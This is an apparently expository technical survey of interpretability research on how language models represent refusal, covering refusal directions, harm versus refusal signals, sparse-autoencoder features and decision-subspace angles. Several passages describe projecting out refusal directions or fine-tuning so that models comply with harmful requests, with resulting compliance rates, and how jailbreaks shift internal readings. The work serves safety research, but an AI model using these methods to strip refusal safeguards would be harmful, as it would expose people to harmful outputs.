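Difference-in-means can only find directions that separate two averages. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions by their effects. They started with a random vector and used gradient descent to adjust it step by step to reduce an error. The error was low if projecting the vector out stopped the model from refusing harmful requests and left its answers to harmless ones unchanged, and if adding the vector made the model refuse harmless requests.

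The last condition reduced side effects. The table shows the TruthfulQA accuracy of seven models before steering and after projecting out each kind of direction.

| Model | No steering | Difference-in-means | Direction found by gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8% | 47.8% | 51.4% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1% | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8% | 48.7% | 51.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5% | 42.9% | 44.0% |
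| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2% | 54.2% | 54.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1% | 58.7% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8% | 63.3% | 67.9% |

On average, the new directions reduced the loss of accuracy on TruthfulQA by 40% and suppressed refusal about as well as the difference-in-means directions. Part of the loss therefore came from using an imprecise direction rather than from weakening refusal. But every model still lost some accuracy, so it may not be possible to suppress refusal without any loss.

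Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions of directions that control refusal. They describe these regions as cones. For two perpendicular vectors b₁ and b₂, the cone contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂, with λ₁ and λ₂ zero or positive (but not both zero)

which is a quarter of a plane. They exclude negative values because moving backwards along b₁ would reduce refusal, cancelling some of the effect of b₂. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and checked each one by drawing 256 directions from it at random. The more dimensions a cone had, the more of its directions worked poorly, especially in smaller models. In Gemma 2 2B, performance fell sharply at five dimensions. The number five therefore depends on how many weak directions one is willing to accept.

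A single mechanism could also produce a cone. Suppose refusal depended only on the activation's component along one direction d. Adding any vector less than 90 degrees from d would increase that component, so a huge range of vectors would cause refusal. The projection results are harder to explain this way. If five perpendicular vectors are equally close to d, each can have a cosine with d of at most about 0.45. Projecting out one of them would reduce the component along d of an activation that lay along d by only a fifth, but many directions in the cones suppressed refusal when Wollschläger and colleagues projected them out.

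Different directions in the cone also worked on different requests. This suggests that the directions affect more than one part of the process, although perpendicular directions are not necessarily independent.

### When perpendicular directions affect each other

Projecting out one direction leaves the activation's component along any perpendicular direction unchanged at that point in the network, but it can change that component in later layers, because they use the whole activation to compute what they add. Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers, (3, 1), and the next layer increases the second number by however much the first exceeds 1. The result is (3, 3). If we project out the first direction before that layer, the activation becomes (0, 1), the layer adds nothing, and the second number stays at 1 instead of rising to 3.

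Wollschläger and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They used gradient descent to find a refusal direction exactly perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction. Using 128 harmful requests, they then projected each direction out of the activations in turn and measured the cosine between the activations and the other direction at every layer. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

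They therefore propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions are representationally independent if projecting out either one doesn't change the cosine between the activations and the other at any layer in question. They modified their search to penalize such changes in the first 90% of layers and to aim for each new direction to be independent of all the previous ones. The search found several refusal directions that came close to meeting the standard. Projecting out these directions one at a time suppressed refusal more than projecting out random vectors did, though directions found later had less effect. In Gemma 2 2B, projecting out four or more of them together suppressed refusal more than difference-in-means did. Combining difference-in-means vectors from several layers gave no such improvement.

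This is good evidence that refusal can depend on several separate signals, but it doesn't show that the model makes several separate decisions, because two signals that don't affect each other can still feed into the same decision. Wollschläger and colleagues also acknowledge that their method is limited because they trained every direction to produce the same target refusals and compliant answers, which they had created by steering with the difference-in-means direction. The search may therefore have missed directions with other effects.

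### What "one direction" can mean

The decision margin is a single number, so if it changes smoothly with the activation, there is one direction in which it rises fastest from any given point. This is true of any model and isn't specific to refusal. Arditi and colleagues found a stronger result: one fixed direction works for most harmful requests. "One direction" is a reasonable description of this result if it means that a single control is enough to raise or lower safety refusals in the models they tested.

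The refusal direction is one of many that can control refusal, as Wollschläger and colleagues found. Llama-2's response to its system prompt shows that a model can still refuse after the direction is removed. A direction also may not change refusal when the form of the answer changes. Arditi and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Panickssery and colleagues, in which a vector from multiple-choice answers changed refusal in multiple-choice tests but not in longer answers.

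A direction may control refusal only over a limited range of steering strengths. Siu and colleagues steered models with weak safety training towards refusal, and found that stronger steering didn't always produce more refusals. At the lowest strength, a weakened Gemma-2-9B complied with fewer harmful requests. At two and three times that strength, it complied with more than it did without steering. A straight line through activation space can be a good approximation near the starting point but a poor one further away.

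Checking a steering vector against one known refusal direction isn't enough to predict its side effects on refusal. The vector could be perpendicular to that direction and still change refusal, either because it lies along another refusal direction or because later layers turn its effect into a change along the known one.

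## Separating the decision from the reasons for it

A direction that predicts refusal could encode the judgement that a request is harmful, the choice to refuse it, or the usual wording of a refusal. These three usually occur together, because chat models tend to refuse requests they recognise as harmful, and to do so in stock phrases. A correlation with refusal therefore doesn't show which one the direction encodes, but steering each should have different side effects. Changing the judgement of harm could also affect warnings and other advice that depends on it, whereas changing the wording might only make the model refuse in different words.

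Experiments can separate them using cases where they disagree, such as harmful requests that a model answers and harmless ones that it refuses.

### Harm and refusal at different tokens

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, collected such cases for Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B. They recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token, just before the answer. Attention can bring information from the whole request to either position. When they deleted the template tokens after the request, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2. This suggests that part of the refusal forms at the template tokens, although a model may also behave oddly without the template it was trained on.

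At each position and layer, they averaged the activations on harmful requests that the model refused and on harmless requests that it answered. They then scored each new activation h by which average it was closer to:

s = cos(h, refused harmful average) − cos(h, answered harmless average)

At the last request token, the score tracked whether the request was harmful. It was mostly positive for harmful requests that the model had answered and mostly negative for harmless requests that it had refused. At the last template token, the signs were reversed, so the score tracked whether the model refused. In Llama-2, this reversal appeared only in later layers.

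Many of the wrongly refused requests used alarming words innocently, as in asking how to "kill" the lights. The score at the last request token still placed them with the harmless requests, so it wasn't just detecting those words. However, the answered and refused harmful requests came partly from different collections, so differences in style could have affected their scores.

### The reversed question

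Zhao and colleagues applied difference-in-means at the two positions to get a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction. In Llama-2, the average cosine between them was about 0.1, or an angle of 84 degrees. Adding either direction could still make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama-3, the harmfulness direction made the model refuse 94% of them at layer 9, its best layer, and the refusal direction made it refuse 100% at layer 11. The harmfulness direction was much less effective in the other two models.

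Counting refusals therefore couldn't show whether the two directions did different things. Zhao and colleagues instead put each request inside a question that asked whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that judges the request harmful has to give the agreeable answer, "Certainly", and "No", which sounds like a refusal, means the request is harmless.

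On harmless requests, adding the harmfulness direction changed Qwen2's answers from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". On harmful requests, subtracting the harmfulness direction changed "Certainly" to "No", and subtracting the refusal direction didn't. The other models gave similar results, though Llama-3 needed a differently worded question because small models sometimes ignored the question and responded to the request it contained.

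This is strong evidence that the harmfulness direction changes the model's assessment of harm, because the direction changed the answer to "Certainly" even though it can also cause refusals. The evidence that the refusal direction does not change the assessment is weaker.

In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, "No" was both a verdict and a typical refusal word. If adding the refusal direction made the model judge a request more harmful but also made it more likely to write "No", the second effect could have hidden the first. Neutral labels such as A and B would avoid this. The experiment also steered different tokens for the two directions. The harmfulness direction was added only to tokens before the question, while the refusal direction was added throughout the prompt, including the template, because it had almost no effect when added to the earlier tokens alone.

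Another experiment by Zhao and colleagues suggests that the last template token doesn't encode only the choice to refuse or comply. They fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of complying with harmful requests. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harm score at the last request token hardly changed. The researchers then took the difference in activations at the last template token between harmful and harmless requests that the fine-tuned model answered. Since the model complied with both, this difference shouldn't have encoded a choice to refuse. But adding it to harmless requests still caused high rates of refusal. Either the last template token also carries information about harm, or the fine-tuned model still produces a refusal signal there and something later overrides it.

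The refusal direction was also more general than the harmfulness direction. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with those for other categories of harm, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. On requests from that category, subtracting either its own harmfulness direction or the one for adult content changed every verdict to "No", but subtracting the one for political campaigning changed only 32%. An intervention on the judgement of harm might therefore affect only a few related categories, while one on refusal would affect many more. The detailed test covered only one category in one model.

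### Tracing refusal back to its causes

If a model represents harm and refusal separately, the next step is to find out how harm leads to refusal. Sparse autoencoders are useful because the directions in their dictionaries, called features, often correspond to recognisable concepts. Each feature has a strength at every token, and researchers infer its meaning from the texts that activate it most.

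Lee, Breck and Arditi (2025), in *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal*, looked for features at layer 5 of Gemma-2 2B that affect the refusal direction at layer 15. If r is the refusal direction, the reading along it at the last prompt token is

R = r·h₁₅(last token)

The refusal gradient at an earlier token t is the derivative of this reading with respect to the layer-5 activation:

g(t) = ∂R / ∂h₅(t)

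The gradient g(t) points in the direction in which a small change to the activation at token t raises R fastest. For a feature with direction d, the dot product g(t)·d estimates how much R rises per unit of the feature added at that token. If the product is 2, adding 0.1 units should raise R by about 0.2. Lee, Breck and Arditi summed these products over all the prompt tokens and selected the features with the highest totals. The estimate holds only for small changes, so they then steered with the selected features to check that these features caused refusal.

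Without steering, Gemma answered three harmless prompts about hugging someone, testing a new bacterium in a laboratory and getting a client to pay for a service. For the hugging prompt, the top features concerned sexual content, sexual violence and domination. A feature for infectious disease ranked highly for the laboratory prompt, as did one for scams for the payment prompt. Adding these features made Gemma refuse and give matching reasons, such as the danger of pathogens. The method also found concepts that made refusal less likely, since the features with the most negative totals for the hugging prompt concerned greetings, farewells and social gestures.

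The reasons given in these refusals are weaker evidence than the fact that steering caused the refusals, because a model could decide to refuse and then write a justification to fit. When Lee, Breck and Arditi added the refusal direction itself, Gemma refused the payment request but also said that charging for a service was legitimate. They describe the study as preliminary. They wrote the prompts by hand to fall near the border between refusal and compliance, and they chose layer 5 arbitrarily.

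Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, tested the link from harm to refusal across seven categories of harm. They used the term "refusal features" for features that mattered in every category and "harm features" for the rest. They then reversed the harm features by multiplying their strengths by −3 and measured the refusal features at the template tokens.

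| Model | Fall in refusal features after reversing harm features | Fall after reversing random features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 48% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 51% | 19% |

The probability that the answer opened with "I" also fell, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 or less for random features. This supports a causal path from specific concepts of harm to a more general refusal signal. But Yeo and colleagues considered only features with directions close to the refusal direction, and classified them by how many categories they appeared in rather than by what they meant, so some of their "harm" features could be refusal features for particular topics.

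### When the direction is mostly wording

A direction can also control refusal by controlling how the answer starts. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a sparse autoencoder to break down a direction that separates refusals from wrong answers. The resulting features concern hedging, official language, politeness and apology, and one produces the standard opening of a refusal. Intervening on this last feature affected refusal, but no other feature was tested this way. The feature was active in every refusal but also in 49% of wrong answers, so its activity alone doesn't identify a refusal.

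These were failures to answer questions rather than refusals of harmful requests, so the result may not transfer. Even if it does, removing an opening such as "I'm sorry" can change the whole answer, because a model that has written those words will usually go on to decline. To establish that a direction affects only wording, researchers would need to show that the model still declines after they remove the direction.

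### Where in the network the choice forms

Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, studied 18 pairs of base models and their chat versions, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes on what each attention and MLP step added to the residual stream. They also converted the stream into next-word scores before and after each step, to measure how much more the step raised the scores of refusal words relative to compliance words on harmful requests than on harmless ones.

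Attention steps carried the clearest information about harm, especially in early layers. MLP steps supplied most of the push towards refusal words, mainly in late layers. Harm was already readable in the base models, and chat training didn't make it consistently more readable. But it did strengthen the MLPs' push towards refusal words in all 18 pairs of base and chat models. The last quarter of the layers supplied a median of 23% of that push in base models and 64% in chat models.

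The choice may form before the last quarter of the layers. A measure based on refusal words favours the layers that prepare the next word, so it could miss an earlier layer that settles the outcome in a form that doesn't yet resemble any word. Weng and colleagues also changed the attention steps in earlier layers, which shifted the final refusal score. Restoring the later MLP steps to their original values then removed much of the shift, so the late MLPs were at least partly passing on an effect that had started earlier.

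Later layers can still change whether a model refuses, even after a probe can detect that a request is harmful. In *SafeDepth* (2026), a probe at layer 16 separates harmful from harmless requests with a score of 0.946, where 1 is perfect. Skipping a single later layer turned a refusal into harmful compliance in six cases, and restoring a skipped layer turned compliance into refusal in one. Seven cases are few, and skipping a whole layer may disrupt much more than refusal.

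Projecting a direction out at one layer at a time is a more precise test. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026), removing the harm direction had its largest effect on refusal at a middle layer, typically between layers 14 and 18. Removing it at layer 4 or 30 changed refusal by only 5 to 8 percentage points. The effect at layer 4 may be weak because later layers compute most of the harm signal, or because they recompute it after its removal. By layer 30 the model has probably already used the signal, so removing it makes little difference.

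Two informal posts from 2026 compare refusal directions layer by layer in small open models. One found that in Llama-3.1 8B, the directions from the middle and late layers were all very similar to one another, but the ones that suppressed refusal best came from layers 8 to 11, near the start of that range.

We should expect high similarity between late layers if they only carry the signal forward. Suppose layer 10 adds 5 units along a direction d on harmful requests, and no later layer adds or removes anything along d. If the activations for harmful and harmless requests differ in no other way, difference-in-means will find the same direction at every layer from 10 onwards. The cosine similarity between the directions at layers 20 and 30 will be 1, although neither layer helped create the signal. High similarity therefore shows that the representation is stable, but not where the model made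 the decision.

The same post found that the direction was less stable in Llama-3.2 1B, where only neighbouring layers had similar directions. The best single direction led the model to comply with about 25% of harmful requests, and combining directions from three layers raised this to 37%.

The other post tested layers of Llama-3.1 8B one at a time and found that layer 12 had the strongest effect on refusal. Projecting out layer 12's direction everywhere led to 97% compliance on harmful requests. Projecting out each layer's own direction also led to 97%, and doing so while skipping layer 12 led to 98%. Its author concludes that refusal is spread redundantly across layers. That may be true, but this test can't establish it, because layer 13 has a similar direction and projecting it out would remove most of what was left in place at layer 12.

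Both posts are small projects that used automatic scoring and haven't had the checks a published paper would get, but their results for Llama-3.1 8B agree with each other and with Arditi and colleagues' choice of layer 12 for the earlier Llama-3 8B. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) also chooses its layer, 10 of 28, by intervention rather than by how well the layer separates harmful from harmless requests.

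The layers where steering works best may be those where harm and refusal are hardest to tell apart. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared Zhao and colleagues' harm and refusal directions at every layer of Llama-3.1 8B. The two were most similar around layer 12 and clearly separate only in late layers. A direction chosen because it controls refusal well could easily contain both the judgement that a request is harmful and the choice to refuse it, even if the two directions are nearly perpendicular at layer 27.

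A late refusal direction may not track the outcome well. At layer 27, Chua and colleagues found that a role-play jailbreak kept the harm reading high but lowered the refusal reading. A jailbreak that rewrote the request gave a low harm reading and a high refusal reading, but the model still complied. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) found that successful jailbreaks lowered the harm reading in most models, but that the size of the drop did not match how often the jailbreaks worked.

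The link from harm to refusal also varies between models. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) examines a multilingual model in which harm was most readable around layer 9. The change in the residual stream that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. When the harm direction was added at layer 10, its effect faded before the output, whereas in Llama-3 adding the harm direction had been enough to cause refusal in most cases.

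### Testing a candidate direction

The practical test is to steer the model with the candidate direction and check whether its assessment of harm changes as well as its answer. This takes two prompts for each request. The first contains only the request, and a judge decides whether the model refuses. The second quotes the request and asks whether it could cause harm. The model answers A or B, and the meanings of the two letters are swapped at random.

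Both prompts need the same vector at the same layer and strength, applied to every prompt token, including those in the template. This avoids the mismatch in Zhao and colleagues' comparison. The strength should be low enough to change only some of the answers. The requests should include harmful and harmless ones, and some that the unsteered model handles wrongly.

| Refusals | Assessment of harm | What the direction probably encodes |
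|---|---|---|
| Change | Changes | The judgement of harm, or a mixture of judgement and choice |
| Change | Stays the same | The choice to refuse, or the wording of refusals |
| Stay the same | Changes | A judgement of harm that doesn't settle the answer |

If the candidate direction changes both refusals and the model's assessment of harm, the researcher can compute a harmfulness direction at the last request token, remove the part of the candidate that lies along it, and repeat the test. If the remainder still changes refusals but no longer changes the assessment, the original direction was probably a mixture of harmfulness and refusal.

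If steering changes only refusals, the direction could still encode either the choice or the wording. Asking the model to answer in another language, or with a REFUSE or COMPLY label, helps tell these apart because it removes the usual opening. The direction should then lose most of its effect if it affects only the wording, and keep it if it encodes the choice.

The experiment needs a random vector of the same length as a control, to show how much change comes from disturbing the model at all. It also needs factual questions with A and B answers, to show whether steering has damaged the model's ability to answer. When the model refuses to assess a request, the researcher should count that separately from a verdict that the request is harmful. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026), removing weights linked to harmful content made a model refuse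 even when the prompt only asked it to detect or explain harm.

Finally, the assessment a model writes when asked may differ from the one that affects its ordinary answers. A useful check is to read the harmfulness direction at the last token of the ordinary request, with and without steering. The steering has to be applied at an earlier layer than the reading, or the added vector could change the reading directly.

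## Building the decision subspace and measuring angles to it

Most of the refusal directions described so far come from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues instead look for directions that track the decision margin. They keep two of these, which span a plane called the decision subspace. They then find a plane for each category of request and measure the angles between that plane and the decision subspace. Several choices in this procedure affect how the angles should be interpreted.

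### From requests to contrast vectors

Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 and Gemini write 100 requests in each of five categories: harmful, copyright, sexual content, deceptive or malicious, and against platform policy. They used 60 requests per category to find directions and kept the rest for validation and testing. They repeated the analysis on eight categories of harmful requests from publicly available safety tests. They also applied it to sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever a user claims, across five subjects.

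For request i, the contrast vector at a given layer is

Δᵢ = h(request i, told to follow safety policies) − h(request i, told to comply)

where h is the activation at the last prompt token. Stacking the vectors for N requests gives a matrix Δ with N rows and d columns, where d is the size of the residual stream.

This contrast mostly captures the instruction's effect on the model, unlike difference-in-means on harmful and harmless requests. The two may not be interchangeable, since the safety subspaces that Wang and colleagues built had little effect on refusals that came from an instruction. Applying findings about the refusal direction to the decision subspace would first require measuring the angle between them, which Sharma and colleagues don't report.

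Layer −8 of Llama-3 8B is the 25th of 32, well after layer 12, where Arditi and colleagues found their refusal direction. By the 25th layer, the model may already be computing the word REFUSE as its output, so a direction that tracks the margin could partly encode that label.

### Centring removes the average contrast

The next step subtracts the average contrast vector from every row:

Δ_c,ᵢ = Δᵢ − Δ̄, where Δ̄ = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

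Centring subtracts Δ̄, the vector that difference-in-means would keep. Suppose three requests have the contrast vectors (4, 1), (4, 0) and (4, −1). Their average is (4, 0), so the instruction mainly moves activations along the first coordinate. Centring leaves (0, 1), (0, 0) and (0, −1), where the first coordinate is always zero. If the contrast vectors were (2, 0), (4, 0) and (6, 0) instead, centring would leave (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), which still vary along the first coordinate. Centring therefore preserves the instruction's main direction only if the instruction moves some requests further along it than others.

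The first principal component of the difference vectors can miss the direction they share, which is a serious limitation for steering. In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) consider the extreme case where every pair of activations differs by the same vector. The average difference recovers that vector exactly, but the first principal component is undefined because the differences have no variance. Im and Li also prove that, of all fixed vectors, the average difference minimizes the mean squared error between the steered activations and their targets.

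They then steered a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model towards seven behaviours and measured the effect with multiple-choice questions. The average difference worked best for all seven. For refusal, the model chose the intended answer 90% of the time with the average difference and 64% with the first principal component of the differences. These tests added vectors to an older model, so they don't show how well projecting out principal components works.

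Wang and colleagues provide more recent evidence, which includes projecting subspaces out. They built the subspaces in three ways. Principal component analysis (PCA) subtracts the average from the contrast vectors before finding directions. Their version of singular value decomposition (SVD) finds similar directions but keeps the average. Clustering, the third method, gives the average contrast when there is only one cluster. All three methods controlled safety refusals in Qwen2.5-3B, but only SVD and clustering, which keep the average, did so effectively in Llama-3.1-8B.

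Sharma and colleagues centre their data so that the components reflect variation between requests rather than a shared offset. That suits a study of how requests differ, but the resulting decision subspace could leave out the direction that changes refusal most. One solution is to keep both the shared offset and the variation. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) builds a refusal subspace from the average difference between refusing and compliant responses and the three leading singular vectors of the differences between pairs.

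Centring in a steering toolkit doesn't always remove the average contrast. *EasySteer* (2025) offers a method called Center PCA, which subtracts the midpoint of each pair from both of its activations. This leaves +Δᵢ/2 and −Δᵢ/2, which already average to zero, so the average contrast still influences the result. Its other variant, Diff PCA, applies PCA to the differences and would lose the average contrast if the PCA routine centres its input, as most do.

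### Picking the components that track the margin

Sharma and colleagues pool the contrast vectors from all categories and decompose the centred matrix:

Δ_c = U S Wᵀ

The columns w₁, w₂, … of W are the principal components, in decreasing order of how much the contrast vectors vary along them. The score of request i on component j is the dot product

sᵢⱼ = Δ_c,ᵢ · wⱼ

The next step is to correlate each component's scores with the decision margins μᵢ of the same requests, and rank the components by

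|corr(sⱼ, μ)|

The absolute value is necessary because the sign of a principal component is arbitrary (w and −w are equally valid). The two components with the highest values span the decision subspace and form the columns of the matrix V_dec.

A component can therefore belong to the decision subspace even if it explains little variance. Suppose one component explains 40% of the variance and has a correlation of 0.2 with the margin, another explains 15% and has a correlation of −0.7, and a third explains 5% and has a correlation of 0.6. The decision subspace would consist of the last two.

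Sharma and colleagues describe pooling the categories to compute the scores, although their notation seems to use one category at a time. Only pooling fits their results. If they had chosen the decision subspace from a category's own principal components, which are perpendicular to one another, it would either share a component with that category's subspace or be perpendicular to it. Every angle would then be 0 or 90 degrees, but they report many values in between.

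Pooling categories can introduce a confound. Suppose a model firmly refuses harmful requests but often accepts copyright requests. Any component that separates violence from song lyrics will then correlate with the margin, even if it has no relation to the decision within either category. Subtracting each category's average from its contrast vectors and margins removes this confound. Sharma and colleagues don't specify whether they subtract one average for the whole pool or one for each category.

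Some components may also correlate with the margin by chance. The 300 pooled requests give up to 299 components. A component unrelated to the margin would typically have a correlation of about 0.06 in either direction, and the largest of 299 such correlations would be about 0.17. Researchers should therefore report the correlations of the components they choose and check them on new requests. Sharma and colleagues write that the correlation falls off quickly after the first two components, but they give no values.

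Plots of the variance explained by the leading components differ between models. In Llama-3.3-70B, the top two components explain over 60% of the variance, fairly consistently across layers. In Gemma-3-27B, their share varies more with depth, and in Mistral-Small-24B the variance is spread more evenly over many components. The smaller Llama, Gemma and Mistral models differ in much the same way. The plots suggest that the contrast vectors in Llama mostly vary along a few directions. They don't establish that the decision is low-dimensional, because a component can explain a lot of variance and have nothing to do with the margin.

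### Residualisation and the behaviour subspaces

All categories may look alike simply because they all involve refusing. To compare what else they have in common, Sharma and colleagues remove the decision subspace from every contrast vector:

Δ_⊥ = Δ_c (I − V_dec V_decᵀ)

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For example, if the decision subspace consists of the first two coordinates, the contrast vector (3, 1, 2, 0) becomes (0, 0, 2, 0). This step is called residualisation.

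Applying PCA to a category's residualised contrast vectors then gives the category's behaviour subspace. Sharma and colleagues keep the top two components as the columns of a matrix B. They also compute a raw version, B_raw, from the centred contrast vectors before residualisation, and use B_raw for their interventions.

The raw version is also the only one that shows how close a category is to the decision subspace. Residualised vectors have no component in that subspace, so any subspace they span is at 90 degrees to it. If every category comes out at 90 degrees, the analysis most likely used B instead of B_raw.

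### Principal angles

Two lines through a point have one angle between them, but two planes in a large space need two, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one plane and a unit vector in the other. The second is the angle between the unit vectors perpendicular to these, one in each plane. *Blade Products and the Angle Bivector of Subspaces* (2019) explains that two subspaces are perpendicular only if all their principal angles are 90 degrees, and that the number of zero angles is the number of dimensions they have in common.

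The angles come from a small matrix of dot products:

M = B_rawᵀ V_dec

θᵢ = arccos σᵢ

where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ are the singular values of M. The columns of both matrices have to be perpendicular unit vectors.

*Reasoning-Preserving Fine-Tuning of Post-RL LLMs with Null-Basis LoRA* (2026) derives this result. Any unit vector in the behaviour subspace is B_raw a for some unit vector a with two entries, and any unit vector in the decision subspace is V_dec b for some unit vector b. The cosine of the angle between them is

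(B_raw a)ᵀ (V_dec b) = aᵀ M b

By a standard property of matrices, the largest value of aᵀ M b is the largest singular value of M, so that singular value is the cosine of the smallest angle. Repeating the argument with vectors at right angles to the first pair gives the second singular value.

For example, let e₁, e₂, e₃ and e₄ be unit vectors along four coordinates. Suppose e₁ and e₂ span the decision subspace, and the two columns of B_raw are

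b₁ = cos 30° · e₁ + sin 30° · e₃

b₂ = e₄

The only non-zero dot product between the two sets is b₁ · e₁ = cos 30° = 0.866. M therefore has 0.866 in its top-left corner and zeros elsewhere. Its singular values are 0.866 and 0, so the angles are 30 and 90 degrees. The behaviour subspace has one direction fairly close to the decision subspace and another with no component in it.

The angles don't depend on which perpendicular unit vectors represent each plane. This is useful because PCA can return quite different vectors for the same plane when two components explain similar amounts of variance.

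The decomposition also identifies the closest directions, called principal vectors. *Angles between subspaces and their tangents* (2012) shows that multiplying each basis by the matching singular vectors of M gives these vectors. They are worth computing because the two components of the decision subspace may have very different correlations with the margin, and a behaviour subspace could be close only to the one with the weaker correlation.

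Very small angles are hard to tell apart by their cosines, which are almost equal. *Investigating Hamiltonian Dynamics by the Method of Covariant Lyapunov Vectors* (2025) reports that even double-precision arithmetic can't distinguish angles below about 10⁻⁸ this way, and avoids the problem with a hybrid algorithm from the Python library SciPy. Precision is a more practical issue in language models, which often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which the largest number below 1 is about 0.996, the cosine of 5 degrees. Researchers should convert activations to at least 32-bit numbers before computing angles.

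### The angles in three models

The table shows both principal angles between each category's subspace and the decision subspace at layer −8.

| Category | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10.0°, 87.8° | 57.2°, 72.0° | 72.8°, 88.6° |
| Copyright | 9.6°, 83.4° | 37.2°, 89.3° | 71.6°, 83.2° |
| Deceptive or malicious | 7.0°, 79.9° | 75.2°, 87.7° | 34.9°, 87.7° |
| Sexual content | 5.9°, 85.0° | 79.7°, 89.9° | 56.4°, 88.9° |
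| Against policy | 5.9°, 88.3° | 49.0°, 85.1° | 64.5°, 87.5° |

In Llama, every category has one direction almost inside the decision subspace and another nearly perpendicular to it. In Gemma and Mistral, the angle between the closer direction and the subspace varies much more between categories.

Sharma and colleagues report 54 pairs of angles at this layer, including those for sycophancy and the public safety tests. The larger angle exceeds 70 degrees in 50 of them. The four exceptions are Llama's sycophancy subspaces for geography, history, mathematics and science, which are within 24 degrees of the decision subspace in both dimensions. In 18 of the 54 pairs, all from Gemma or Mistral, even the smaller angle exceeds 70 degrees. A category therefore usually shares at most one dimension with the decision subspace, and often shares very little with it.

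This makes the average of the two angles a poor measure of decision coupling, although Sharma and colleagues use it in some of their plots. In Gemma, the average is 64.6 degrees for harmful requests and 63.3 for copyright requests. But the smaller angle is 57.2 degrees for harmful requests and 37.2 for copyright requests, so the copyright subspace is much closer to the decision subspace. The average also can't fall below 45 degrees when one of the angles is 90. It is better to report both angles and use the smaller one to compare categories.

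### Overlap and what counts as chance

To compare two categories with each other, Sharma and colleagues use overlap, the mean squared cosine of the principal angles between their residualised subspaces:

overlap(m, m′) = (1/k) Σ cos² θᵢ = (1/k) ‖BₘᵀBₘ′‖²

Here k is the number of dimensions, normally two, and the last expression is the sum of the matrix's squared entries, divided by k. In the worked example, this gives (0.75 + 0)/2 = 0.375.

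A pair of planes with both angles at about 52 degrees would also give 0.375. The number can be the same whether one direction is largely shared or two are each partly shared, so the angles are worth reporting here as well.

*Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods* (2025) proves that two random k-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space have an expected overlap of exactly k/d. For two planes, the matrix has four entries, each the dot product of two random unit vectors. The square of such a dot product averages 1/d, so the four squares add up to 4/d on average, and dividing by two gives 2/d. When d is 4,096, this is about 0.0005. If the subspaces have different numbers of dimensions, the chance level is the larger number divided by d, according to *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025), which uses a closely related measure.

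Random low-dimensional subspaces of a residual stream are nearly at right angles to each other. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found an average angle of about 88.7 degrees between such subspaces in a residual stream with about 4,000 dimensions. An angle of 80 degrees is therefore well below the angle expected by chance, even though two directions that far apart have little in common.

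Exceeding chance is a weak test, however, because language models don't use their activation space randomly. Contrast vectors from the same prompt templates will probably vary along some of the same directions whatever the topic. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) used the same overlap measure on four-dimensional subspaces from four domains, including medicine and code. Persona subspaces from different domains had an overlap of 0.513, about 657 times the chance level, but the overlaps for style (0.801) and topic (0.455) were also far above chance.

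A more informative control would be to run the whole procedure on a contrast unrelated to refusal, such as instructions to write formally or informally. If formality subspaces from different categories overlap as much as the refusal subspaces do, the overlap is weak evidence about refusal.

The 11 refusal directions that Joad and colleagues found offer a rough comparison. The cosines between them are typically 0.4 to 0.6. The overlap between two single directions is their squared cosine, so these values correspond to overlaps of 0.16 to 0.36. The average residualised overlaps in Gemma and Mistral, 0.27 and 0.33, fall in this range. However, the methods differ, and the harmless average shared by the 11 directions inflates the cosines between them.

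### Residualisation lowers overlap in only one model

Sharma and colleagues argue that raw overlap is high because all categories share the decision signal, and that residualisation reveals how the categories differ. Their averages over the last 12 layers support this for only one of the three models. The table shows the mean overlap between categories after removing different numbers of decision components.

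| Decision components removed | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw) | 0.833 | 0.246 | 0.301 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.266 | 0.332 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.26 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.30 |

With the standard two components, overlap falls in Llama but rises slightly in Gemma and Mistral, where raw overlap isn't high to begin with.

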